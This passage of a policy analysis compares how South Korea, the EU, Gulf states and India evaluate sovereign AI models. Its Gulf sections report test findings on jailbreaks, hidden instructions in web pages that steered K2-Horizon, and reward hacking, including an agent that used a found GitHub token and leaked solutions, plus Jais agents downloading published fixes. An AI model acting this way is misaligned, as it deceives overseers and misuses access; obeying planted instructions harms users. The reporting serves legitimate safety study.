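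The ministry might also have seen less need for points because Korea regulates AI separately through its AI Basic Act. And the government tests some models outside the competition. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the government published its results for a Kakao model in December 2025.

### The independence test

For independence, the ministry instead set minimum conditions, and a team that failed to meet them was disqualified regardless of its score. The project notice defined an independent model as one developed in Korea from design through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model did not meet this definition.

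The test had technical, policy and ethical parts. The technical part allowed open-source components but required a team to reset the model's weights to starting values, so that nothing learned elsewhere remained, and then train the model itself. The policy part required that Korea be able to keep developing the model at any time and control its use in any situation, without license restrictions or outside interference. The ethical part covered following license terms and disclosing which earlier work a team had drawn on. The word "ethical" is misleading here, because a model could pass all three parts and still explain how to build a weapon.

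Naver Cloud failed the test in January 2026. It had cleared the benchmark threshold, and its combined scores put it in the top four of five teams, which would have been enough to advance. But its model used open-source encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process, and Naver had not retrained them from newly initialized weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* notes that the encoders carried no license restrictions. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should have shown "concrete, demonstrable efforts" to reset the weights and rebuild them with its own data. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver and NC AI, which had scored poorly. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

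This went further than state controllability requires, because nobody could recall encoders that Naver had already downloaded, and no license stopped Naver from changing them. But Naver hadn't shown that it could build such encoders itself. The ministry was paying for Korean know-how as well as for a model that Korea controls, and a team that borrows a key component demonstrates less know-how.

Ministry officials justified the rule by citing leaks of state secrets and threats to national security, and a component trained abroad might contain flaws that its user cannot find. But the rule also makes safety harder to achieve, because a team can't reuse the refusal training in someone else's model. It has to train its own model to refuse, and it earns perhaps 2 points for doing so.

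A points system also lets a team make up for poor safety with good mathematics, but under the pass-or-fail condition on independence, no score could make up for borrowed encoders. To treat safety the same way, the ministry would have had to set a maximum attack success rate (the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer) and remove any team whose model exceeded it. The minimum standards in the published accounts concern benchmark performance and independence. Korea rejected an otherwise strong bid because of where some of its weights came from, as the first prediction would suggest.

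### The dispute over Motif

The ministry filled one of the empty places with Motif Technologies, a startup it had turned down in 2025. In the second round Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry eliminated Motif's model despite having ranked it the best from outside the United States and China.

Motif led LG by 16 points on the index, the project's main performance test, but Edaily calculated that this lead shrank to 4 points in the final score because the index was worth only 25 points. Motif then lost ground on usability and practical application. After the first round, the ministry had raised the points related to independence and usability from 10 to 15 in response to calls for stricter checks. A wide lead in safety would have helped a team far less than Motif's lead in general ability, which was not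 enough to save it.

Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry had at first withheld even the name of the top team in each category. Two days after the results, under pressure over its use of public money, it released those names and scores but not each company's total. In October the competition still had only three teams. For the NIA benchmark, the published figures give only the best team's overall score, so they don't show how any of the models did on safety.

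The competitors also help to write the rules. The ministry revises its goals every six months to keep up with the technology, and it settles the criteria for each round in consultation with the teams, as Edaily reported. This has practical advantages, since the teams know which tests are out of date. It is also a poor way to get a demanding safety test. Each team has a reason to argue for tests on which it does well, and a strict pass-or-fail test on misuse is a risk to all of them. (That is an inference from their incentives; there is no public record of what the teams asked for.)

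### Doubts and a second program

By September 2026 the ministry was questioning the project itself. The gap between Korean models and the best foreign ones had become obvious, especially after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". After reports that the ministry might skip the final round, Bae promised that the project would continue. He argued that industry also needs models chosen for cost, speed, security and specialization, and that not all of these have to be frontier models.

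In October the ministry announced a separate program to develop a frontier model, in which the state will make an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. It also reports that participating companies must match the state's investment with private money. The program is due to start in March 2027. The older project is in its third round, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February.

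Several experts doubt that Korea needs both the sovereign model project and a new frontier model program. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say first what the new program is meant to achieve, since next year's frontier will differ from today's.

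One safety-related reason Bae gave was that Korea needs a frontier model to respond to cybersecurity threats. This resembles Leicht's expectation that a frightened middle power will pay for defenses before safeguards on models. But a model good enough to defend Korean networks would also be good enough to attack other countries' networks, so the argument that national models are too weak to be dangerous would no longer justify a 2-point weight. When the ministry announced the August results, it had not settled the scoring for the older project's third round. It planned to publish the application criteria for the frontier program by the end of October.

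### Korean criteria for buying AI products

Korean agencies also buy ordinary AI products, such as software for hospitals or city offices. The Public Procurement Service, which runs central purchasing, is developing separate criteria for these products. OECD's *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea* lists the headings as model appropriateness, robustness, transparency, risk management over the product's life, and fit with public-sector uses. The criteria differ among three purchasing routes: innovation procurement, a scheme for designating excellent products, and framework contracts with several suppliers.

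These headings relate more closely to safety than the ones the science ministry used to choose its five teams. Robustness could include resistance to adversarial prompts, and risk management over a product's life could cover what happens when a model starts misbehaving after installation. Neither is certain, because the headings have no tests or point weights. The framework is non-binding and still under development. One of its main purposes is to identify "AI-washed" products, which are conventional software that suppliers market as AI. The OECD notes that the contracting authorities have limited capacity to evaluate AI, so an agency that adopted the criteria might have to rely on a supplier's claims about robustness.

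The purchasing agency may think more about risk than the science ministry, which funds the models, because the agency has to deal with the complaints if it installs a faulty product. The ministry answers for whether Korea has a competitive AI industry. This fits the incentive argument, but draft guidance is weak evidence for it.

### The EU's sovereignty score

The Commission turned sovereignty into a number in October 2025, when it published the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025). It wrote the framework for a tender to supply cloud services, meaning rented computing, storage and software platforms, to EU institutions and agencies. It sets eight objectives with these weights:

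| Objective | Weight | What the Commission looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Where the owners, decision-makers and financing are |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, where data goes, who controls the AI |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign vendor |
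| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open licenses and freedom from lock-in |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, and EU control over security monitoring |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use and reuse of hardware |

For each objective, the Commission divides a bidder's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the weight. The sovereignty score is the sum of the eight results:

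score = Σ weightₙ × (pointsₙ ÷ maximumₙ)

A bidder with half marks on data and AI and full marks everywhere else would score 95%. With half marks on the supply chain instead, the bidder would score 90%. This score is only one part of the quality score for the whole bid, which reduces its effect on the final ranking.

A bidder must reach a minimum level before its score counts. The Commission rates each objective on a five-step scale called SEAL, for Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level. At SEAL-0, non-EU parties have exclusive control under foreign law. At SEAL-2, EU law applies and courts can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain. At SEAL-3, non-EU parties have only marginal control, and at SEAL-4 they have none. A bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, so excellent data protection can't make up for a foreign-controlled supply chain. The European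 Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* states that the SEAL level takes precedence over the score. As in Korea, the buyer made independence a condition of entry and then awarded further points for it.

The Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2. Under its guidance, if a foreign supplier is cut off, a SEAL-2 service keeps running but gets no more updates or security patches. At SEAL-3, the provider must guarantee continuity, and member states must have no exposure to foreign export controls. The Commission published this guidance on June 1, 2026, eleven days before the US government used export controls to block foreign users from two of Anthropic's models.

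### The award

The European Commission (2025) opened the tender in October for up to four providers over six years, and awarded contracts worth €180 million in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three of the four winners reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. The group includes the French AI developer Mistral and relies on S3NS, the Thales-controlled cloud that runs on Google's technology.

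No provider could realistically have reached SEAL-4, which requires a European supply chain down to the chips. The guidance acknowledges this and suggests relaxing the level for now. It also acknowledges that bidders largely assessed themselves, which left officials with a lot to check. Self-assessment is manageable for server locations and company ownership, but buyers would have much less evidence for checking a bidder's claims about how a model behaves.

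### What counts as AI in the framework

Data and AI together account for 10% of the sovereignty score. One of the four factors in this category is mainly about AI and covers how far Europeans develop, train, host and govern the models. Another includes the ability to audit how people use a model. The other two concern encryption keys and the location of data. If the four factors counted equally, European control of models would be worth 2.5% of the score.

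Even that factor is about who made the model. Under this objective, the guidance's summary of SEAL-2, the level bidders had to reach, covers encryption, localization, deletion and logs, but not AI. The summary of SEAL-3 adds AI designed in the EU. A bidder would do better with a European model that answers every dangerous request than with an American one that refuses them. Security and compliance, another 10%, covers certificates, breach reports and who watches the logs. These measures protect the service from intruders, but don't address authorized users who ask a model for help with a cyberattack.

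Some of the requirements would affect safeguards anyway. The framework rewards providers for giving the customer sole control over the encryption keys. A provider that can't read what its customers do can't monitor their accounts for misuse, so the customer would have to do it. That arrangement is sensible against outsiders but useless if the customer is the one misusing the system. At SEAL-4, the guidance lists unalterable logs and audits by European teams. These could help restrain the state, because an official who had asked an assistant for a list of the government's critics could not erase the record. But someone independent would need the right to read those logs, and the framework allows the customer to oversee them.

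The 10% is a poor measure of how much AI safety matters to the Commission. According to the framework, the weights for legal matters and for security are low partly because the procurement procedure already contains strong safeguards in those areas. The EU also has its AI Act, which places duties directly on model developers. More basically, the Commission was buying cloud services, so the tender is weak evidence of what it would ask of a language model. The tender is still good evidence that the Commission will pay for independence from foreign suppliers.

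Buyers may also use the framework for purchases other than cloud services, however. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages all public and private organizations to use it and presents it as a way to assess digital services in general. A ministry that used it to choose an AI assistant would get detailed information about the assistant's ownership but none about its behavior, unless the ministry added its own questions.

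### The proposed EU law

The Commission's June 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act would make a similar approach part of EU law. Member states would have to assess what level of sovereignty each part of their public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The annexes to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels with pass-or-fail criteria instead of points. Level 1 requires that the provider, its infrastructure and its customers' data be in the EU, with exceptions if the public body asks for them. Level 3 also requires that staff be EU citizens and, as a rule, that no foreign country or company control the provider.

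The annexes do not rule out US providers, although Tech Times reported that such providers could not legally qualify. At level 2, a provider under foreign control can still pass if it shows that its owner cannot reach the data, disrupt the service or make it comply with foreign sanctions. An American company probably could not show this while the CLOUD Act applies to it.

The criteria contain one condition specifically about AI. From level 2 upward, nobody may use data the service generates to train or fine-tune an AI system that a foreign country or company operates. Auditors would look for contract clauses, diagrams of data flows and model cards, the documents in which developers usually describe what a model can do and how they tested it. To check this condition, the auditors would want the model's name, version, and training and validation sources, and a statement that the data stays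 in the EU.

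## What the Gulf states ask of their national models

Gulf governments publish few of the contracts behind their national models, so the best remaining evidence is what the builders chose to test and report. This is less direct evidence of what the buyer wants than South Korea's points. A builder may run a safety test because a ministry asked for it or because other developers run it, and it may also run tests that it doesn't report.

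### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi backs three families of AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, makes Falcon. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the emirate founded, makes K2. It also makes the Arabic model Jais with Inception42 and the American chip company Cerebras Systems. Separately, OpenAI has worked on an Emirati version of ChatGPT. The UAE's federal government says it wants the country to be a world leader in AI by 2031. The developers describe narrower aims. The K2 team wants to publish everything about how it made its models, and the Jais team wants models that can carry out tasks for Arabic speakers.

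*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the university's K2 Team, documents six open-weight models and a large set of safety tests. In the chat tests, each model answered 16,458 prompts and another AI model graded the answers. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 97.6% on refusing plainly harmful requests, but only 76% on refusing to assist with cyberattacks, its weakest area of direct harm. It is somewhat less resistant than its predecessor, K2-V2, to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), but it wrongly refuses far fewer harmless requests.

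The team also ran four tests specific to the Emirates. One consists of hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and critical infrastructure, sorted into 23 kinds of harm. K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of them, but two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, refused 96%, so most of the requests must be easy to recognize as harmful. K2-Horizon's lower refusal rate for cyberattacks, 76%, is therefore not good evidence that its builders protect the royal family better than the victims of hackers.

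The choice of tests is more informative than the scores. The Emirati tests include a quiz based on a private collection of facts about the country's leadership, but they do not cover deception by the model or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. However, K2-Horizon does discuss Emirati politics. It answered 71% of deliberately leading questions with full neutrality and declined 12%, while K2-V2 had declined 29.5%.

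The chat tests assume the attacker is an ordinary user with no special access. They therefore cover a citizen who uses the model against the government, but not an official who uses it against citizens. This is a serious omission in a region where governments restrict speech and watch their critics.

K2-Horizon did much worse as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The team tested it on 254 malicious tasks in isolated environments, and it gave the attacker usable help in 41.7% of them. It fully refused 30% of malicious tasks involving files, compared with 85% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In another test, the user's request was innocent, but a web page or file the model had to read contained harmful instructions. K2-Horizon gave usable help toward the hidden goal in 25 of 40 cases. A ministry assistant that reads letters from the public would face the same attack.

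The team's explanation is that the model recognizes the vocabulary of an attack better than it recognizes a harmful action. The team advises against letting any model in its flagship family work unattended or with broad authority.

One K2 test concerns alignment in the narrow sense. The team gave the largest model 89 computer tasks, with eight attempts at each, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. The team then used another model to search those 500 for reward hacking, where an AI passes the test without doing the task as intended. The search found 24 cases, or 4.8%. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, and used leaked material from the test's own solution to finish. The builders looked for one kind of misalignment, and their audit would not reveal a model that resists shutdown or hides its aims.

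### Jais and Falcon

*Jais 3* (2026) describes six models made by further training the finished K2-Horizon models in Arabic. The Jais team cites earlier research showing that such training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. The largest Jais 3 model still refused 98% of requests from HarmBench, a standard English set of harmful requests, and 93.5% of 1,254 harmful requests written by native Arabic speakers. HarmBench includes some questions about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, but *Jais 3* gives no separate score for them.

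The more unusual political test covers subjects such as repression, human rights and disputed history. It grades each answer twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. A refusal or an answer that gives both sides counts as safe from both. The largest Jais 3 model scored 98.7% from the government's point of view and 99.6% from the opposition's. This method rewards a model for never taking a position. An accurate statement that a government had jailed a journalist might count as unsafe from that government's point of view.

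Jais 3's safety tests don't match its intended uses very well. The model is meant to plan work, operate a computer terminal and edit files, but its four safety benchmarks grade only written answers, and the model it was built from failed most often when it had to act. The Jais team did notice that models working as agents with internet access tried to download the published fix for a coding task instead of writing their own. The team cut off internet access for that test, which made the scores fairer but didn't address the behavior.

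Earlier versions of Jais relied more on safeguards outside the model. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes a public chat service that combined safety training with safety prompts, keyword filters and external classifiers. *Jais 2* (2026) tested a standing instruction to put safety, legality and respect first, and found that it reduced unsafe answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out such an instruction. Jais 3 needs it less, since its 7-billion-parameter model refused 96% of HarmBench requests without relying on the older design, compared with 81% for the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2.

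The Jais team also tested Falcon. The largest version it tested, Falcon-H1-34B, refused 88% of the harmful Arabic requests but only 55.5% of those in HarmBench. On the political questions, 93% of its answers counted as safe from the government's point of view. It seems more cautious about politics than about misuse. But Google's Gemma 4 scored even higher on the political questions, so such caution isn't evidence of a Gulf government's influence. The test also comes from a rival developer, and Falcon-H1 is older than Jais 3.

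### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, introduced the ALLaM models because models trained mainly on English handled Arabic language and culture poorly. Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, then built a public chat service on the 34-billion-parameter version, as Nacar (2025) describes in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*.

According to *ALLaM* (2024), the models went through comprehensive safety training, but developers must run their own thorough safety evaluations before using them. Humain is responsible for those evaluations for the chat service. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, notes that public descriptions of ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar emphasize culture and language more than training against specific harms.

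ALLaM did better on general safety tests than on political ones. Fanar's builders compared nine models, and a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM came first in resisting jailbreaks and in their general safety category. In the Jais team's tests, an ALLaM model of the same size refused 92% of HarmBench requests, but only 61% of its answers to political questions counted as safe from the government's point of view, the lowest share among models of similar size. These results are some evidence that political answers were not the Saudi state's main concern.

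These scores come from a small preview model and may not hold for the larger one Humain uses. Nacar tested the larger model through Humain's website and judged it ready for real-world use. He ran 23 prompts five times each, covering dialects, facts, arithmetic, creative writing and safety. Only a few of the prompts can have tested safety, which is too few to show that the model handles misuse well enough for real-world use.

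Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) report worse results on a harder test in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*. They wrote 801 Arabic prompts that use eight kinds of attack, tried them on seven models, including ALLaM, Fanar and two American ones, and had people grade the answers. Most of the models failed to defend against 50% of the unsafe prompts, and weapons and illicit substances were among the worst categories. The American models were older ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results do not show how the Gulf models compare with current commercial ones.

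Abed and colleagues also found that AI graders such as GPT-4o graded poorly compared with humans, which is a reason for caution about the high refusal rates that builders report. The K2 team used GPT-4o to grade most of its agent tests, and a newer model for chat.

### Qatar

Qatar has the clearest link between a ministry and a model. According to *Fanar* (2025), its Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored the first Fanar models, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute built, to enable sovereign AI development. The second generation came out in March 2026. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives three benefits of owning the whole system: it can follow national values, Qatar controls the data, and the institute can quickly change how the system handles culturally sensitive subjects.

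The builders' claim to depend on no outside AI provider is only partly true. The institute built its main 27-billion-parameter model on Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on 256 Nvidia chips. Qatar can run and change it without asking Google, but the model would have failed South Korea's independence test.

Abbas and colleagues scored Fanar and eight other models in nine categories of safety. Fanar came second overall but last in "Safety & Alignment", where it scored 86.5 against 92.8 for Google's own chat version of Gemma 3. It resisted jailbreaks better than Google's version, scoring 59.7 against 48.0. None of the nine categories is specifically about weapons, or about models that deceive or resist their operators.

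The Jais team found that Fanar refused 94.5% of the harmful Arabic requests but only 59% of the harmful English requests in HarmBench. The two sets contain different requests, so language may not explain the whole gap. Still, Fanar works in both languages, so an attacker can choose the one in which it refuses less often.

The public service also checks prompts against a blocklist and looks for signs of an attack before the model answers. A separate model called FanarGuard then checks the answer, and another component checks religious content. Abbas and colleagues write that these checks satisfy the strict requirements of "Sovereign Governance". Their statement links the checks to the state's aims, but not to a contract or a named rule.

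### How FanarGuard works

FanarGuard scores an answer to a prompt from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and, separately, for cultural fit. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether it is acceptable to eat frog meat. An answer that calls the meat a safe delicacy is harmless by ordinary standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

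The researchers built the filter in five steps:

1. **Choosing the topics.** They started from answers that Fanar's users had flagged as culturally inappropriate, and expanded these into 27 topics under eight headings. The topics include divorce, male guardianship, abortion, secularism, blasphemy laws and homosexuality. For ordinary harms they relied on the categories in public datasets.
2. **Collecting examples of harm.** They took prompts and answers from public English datasets and put them through Google Translate. They avoided language models for this because those often refuse to translate unsafe text.
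3. **Generating cultural examples.** Language models wrote about 22,000 questions on the 27 topics. Other models, some with their refusals removed, answered them under instructions to follow either Arab and Middle Eastern values or Western liberal ones.
4. **Scoring the examples.** A panel of AI models rated each answer. The researchers then removed many of the high-scoring examples so that acceptable answers would not swamp the rest, which left 468,000 pairs for the harm score.
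5. **Training the filter.** They trained small models to predict the panel's two scores. Fanar uses a version with 4 billion parameters.

The fourth step makes the filter stricter about culture than about harm. For harm, the researchers averaged the panel's ratings, but for culture they took the lowest one. Suppose three judges rate an answer 5 and the fourth rates it 1. Those ratings produce a harm score of 4, which passes a cutoff of 3, but a cultural score of 1, so the filter is trained to block the answer. The judges were also instructed to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when rating harm, so the harm score partly measures cultural fit too.

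The researchers tested the harm score on five public benchmarks using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many harmful cases a filter catches with how often it raises false alarms. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. WildGuard, a larger filter designed for English, scored 0.86 in English but only 0.57 in Arabic, so Fanar's users benefit from a filter made for their language. On HarmBench, though, FanarGuard scored 0.73 in Arabic, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.81.

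Three people rated 1,448 answers on culture. FanarGuard's scores differed from their average by 0.79 points, about as much as one person's ratings differed from the other two's. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that they used few human raters and that the filter judges one exchange at a time. An attacker who spreads a harmful request over several messages may therefore get past it.

### Documented work and gaps

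The three most detailed recent reports cover the following:

| Kind of safety work | K2-Horizon (UAE) | Jais 3 (UAE) | Fanar 2.0 (Qatar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and cultural norms | No separate safety test | Sensitive regional questions | Cultural score in FanarGuard, checks on religious content |
| Political content | Requests and leading questions about Emirati institutions | Answers graded from government and opposition viewpoints | Some FanarGuard topics, such as secularism and Islamic government |
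| Ordinary harmful content | Large chat and agent tests | Arabic and English refusal tests | Safety benchmarks and FanarGuard |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Detailed cyber tests; mass-casualty weapons out of scope | Some HarmBench requests, without a separate score | No separate weapons category |
| Alignment | Audit for reward hacking; deception out of scope | None among the safety tests | None among the safety scores |

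The second prediction was that rules on offensive and political content would be more specific than rules on catastrophic misuse. Fanar fits it well, since its builders wrote their own list of cultural topics but borrowed their categories of harm. K2-Horizon fits only partly. Its builders wrote detailed tests about Emirati institutions and left out mass-casualty weapons, but they tested cyber misuse thoroughly and published embarrassing results. Both cases show only what builders did, though the prediction was about what governments require.

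### US conditions on chips and data centers

The Gulf states must also meet American conditions, because their most ambitious data centers need advanced American chips that require US export licenses. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said that the Emirates had promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

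Diversion means buying chips for an approved data center and then shipping them elsewhere. Washington's main worry is that they will end up in China. Reporting makes missing chips easier to notice. Security rules protect the machines, and any valuable model weights stored on them, against theft. A Chinese company could also rent time on the chips over the internet without moving them, so a data center has to know who its customers are.

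These conditions protect American technology, and none of the published ones sets a safety test that Jais, ALLaM or Fanar must pass. The commitment on AI safety and security that accompanied Microsoft's deal with G42 comes closest, but it sets no public passing standard for a national model. A data center could follow every rule against diverting that technology and still run a model that helps with cyberattacks or compiles lists of dissidents.

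The conditions also cover only the hardware. A Chinese company that cannot rent chips in Abu Dhabi can still download K2-Horizon, along with its training data and code. It would gain little today, because several Chinese open-weight models are stronger. If the Emirates catches up and keeps publishing its models' weights, chip controls will not limit who can use the models.

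## What India and European countries ask of their national models

Unlike the Gulf states, India published the terms on which it funds national models, so readers can compare what the government asked for with what its developers delivered. European countries vary more in how much they disclose. Switzerland released almost everything about its model, while the French armed forces have disclosed only the outline of their agreement with the AI company Mistral.

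### The IndiaAI call for proposals

A division of India's electronics and IT ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI program. One of the mission's seven branches funds foundation models, and another funds "Safe & Trusted AI". On January 30, 2025, the mission invited startups and researchers to propose foundation models trained on Indian data. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* reports that it received 506 proposals. The government's Press Information Bureau lists the 12 developers it chose, including the startup Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay.

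In the call, which the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted, the mission asked for models that learn from diverse Indian data, address problems in areas such as health care and farming, and include "robust mechanisms for bias mitigation, fairness, and ethical AI principles". Its experts would judge proposals on seven criteria: the team, the approach, the timeline, the proposed uses, ethics, scalability and financial viability. The call does not weight these criteria, so it shows priorities less precisely than South Korea's scoring rules do.

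Under ethics, applicants had to commit to fairness, inclusivity and reducing bias. They also had to follow India's data protection and IT laws, along with guidelines on security and ethical AI. The scalability criterion mentions robustness. A developer could meet all these requirements without testing whether its model helps people build weapons or break into networks. The call sets no conditions on models that deceive their operators or on what the government may do with a model. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, a notice for applicants, listed every criterion except ethics, probably for brevity.

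The developers keep the intellectual property, and the government gets a perpetual license for public use. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI* reported that Abhishek Singh, a senior ministry official, said the government would keep "full autonomy" to use the models for the public good. The license protects the government against losing access, but the call does not specify whether it includes the right to retrain a model, which state controllability would require. India is also less strict than South Korea about where a model comes from. Avataar AI, one of the 12 developers, derived its video model from one by the Chinese company Alibaba, which would have disqualified it in South Korea.

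The mission gives developers grants and computing credits as they reach milestones, and may later take equity. Applicants propose their own milestones under the call, although the mission could have required a safety report as one of them. Individual funding agreements may contain stricter terms.

### Instructions on bias

The ministry became more specific once it had chosen developers. In late 2025, officials told them to prioritize reducing bias before release and to build "stringent stress testing" into their work, according to Telecom Live's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*. The subjects needing the most care were caste, gender, food practices, regional and linguistic stereotypes, and ethnic and religious differences.

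Another official said attention should not shift toward "bad actors or miscreants" who feed compromising prompts to the models. The official apparently meant people who provoke a model into saying something inflammatory, rather than hackers or terrorists. But misuse safeguards are meant to withstand hostile prompts, whatever the writer's purpose. These instructions are known only from a press account. They fit the second prediction well, since the officials named the social subjects in detail but gave no similar list for weapons or cyberattacks.

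A ministry can also measure bias. *BharatBBQ* (2025) uses a set of questions to test whether models fall back on stereotypes, and it compares two older Sarvam models in English and seven Indian languages. Sarvam-M had a lower stereotype score than Sarvam-1 in all eight. In Telugu, with instructions in English and no worked examples, Sarvam-M scored 0.21 and Sarvam-1 scored 0.40. Sarvam-M is much larger, and Sarvam built it on a Mistral model, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Still, the mission could have set a maximum score and withheld a payment from any developer that exceeded it.

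### Sarvam's safety training

Sarvam received support worth ₹246.72 crore (about $28 million) from the mission, according to the Press Information Bureau. Sarvam used computing power from the mission to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch in India, then published the weights.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes more safety work than the call required. The company listed risks, some specific to India, and wrote an internal specification of how the models should behave, inspired by the constitutions that leading developers have published. It then used automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and trained the models to give safe answers to those prompts.

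However, Sarvam published no results for any of this. Its tables cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, web search and tool use, but not how often the models refuse harmful requests. The specification is internal, so outsiders can't check whether an answer breaks it.

The order in which Sarvam trained the models makes the missing test more important. The safety examples came during fine-tuning. Sarvam then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets rewards for good attempts. The rewards it describes were for correct answers, following instructions, good formatting and overall quality. Sarvam also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, because the penalty can conflict with earning rewards. The models' refusals could have weakened at this stage without lowering any score in Sarvam's tables. (That is an inference from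 the method, and Sarvam may have checked privately.)

Testing refusals in Indian languages would have taken Sarvam little extra work. It had already translated 110 English prompts on chat, science, mathematics and coding into 22 languages, each in both its native script and the Latin alphabet, and had used Google's Gemini 3 to compare its models' answers with those of other models. Sarvam could have put a few dozen harmful requests through the same process to check whether its models refuse as reliably in Odia as in English.

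The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that both models also had high hallucination rates relative to their accuracy, because they answered far more questions than they should have. A citizen using a public service built on such a model may get an invented pension rule when the right response was "I don't know".

### BharatGen's models without guardrails

BharatGen received the mission's largest grant, ₹988 crore ($112 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. The money was for open-source models suited to Indian needs.

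BharatGen's first model, PARAM-1, was small and worked in Hindi and English. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers prepared the examples for fine-tuning. They first removed anything offensive, casteist, or politically or religiously sensitive in the Indian context. They then used a model from Alibaba to score the remaining examples for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and "alignment", meaning whether an answer matched its question. They kept only examples with full marks on all four.

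Removing sensitive text from training data makes a model less likely to repeat it, but doesn't train the model to respond when a user raises the subject, or to refuse. The main safety test for PARAM-1 was ToxiGen, an American collection of statements about 13 minority groups. PARAM-1 was about as toxic as similar models on this test, or less so. None of the groups is a caste, although caste was the first subject on the ministry's list. The published scores are for English.

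BharatGen's second model, Param2, handles 23 languages and can reason, write code and use tools. In the model's documentation, *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking*, BharatGen includes the entry "No Guardrails" and warns that the model has had no safety alignment. It describes the model as an early checkpoint that is not ready for production, and tells organizations that want to use it to add filters, test it and monitor its output. BharatGen also promises better alignment in future versions.

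This warning is unusually frank, and a developer that admits to having no safeguards does less harm than one that pretends to have them. But the government's platform for sharing models, AIKosh, also offers Param2, and the description there, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), lists the model's abilities without the warning. An official who found the model on a government site could reasonably assume that someone had checked it.

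The Free Press Journal's *India Bets Big On Public Digital Infrastructure Model For AI With BharatGen* (2026) describes how government departments, banks, hospitals and courts are meant to run BharatGen's models on their own machines, even without an internet connection. This helps with data localization and control, but it also means that BharatGen can't watch for misuse or add a filter later. Each institution has to do that safety work itself, probably with less expertise than BharatGen has.

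### The other funded developers

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for public test results from all 12 developers in the program and found none for nine of them in the areas they surveyed. Their review measured only what the models can do and did not cover safety or alignment, even though Agarwal is a senior official at the authority that runs India's national identity system.

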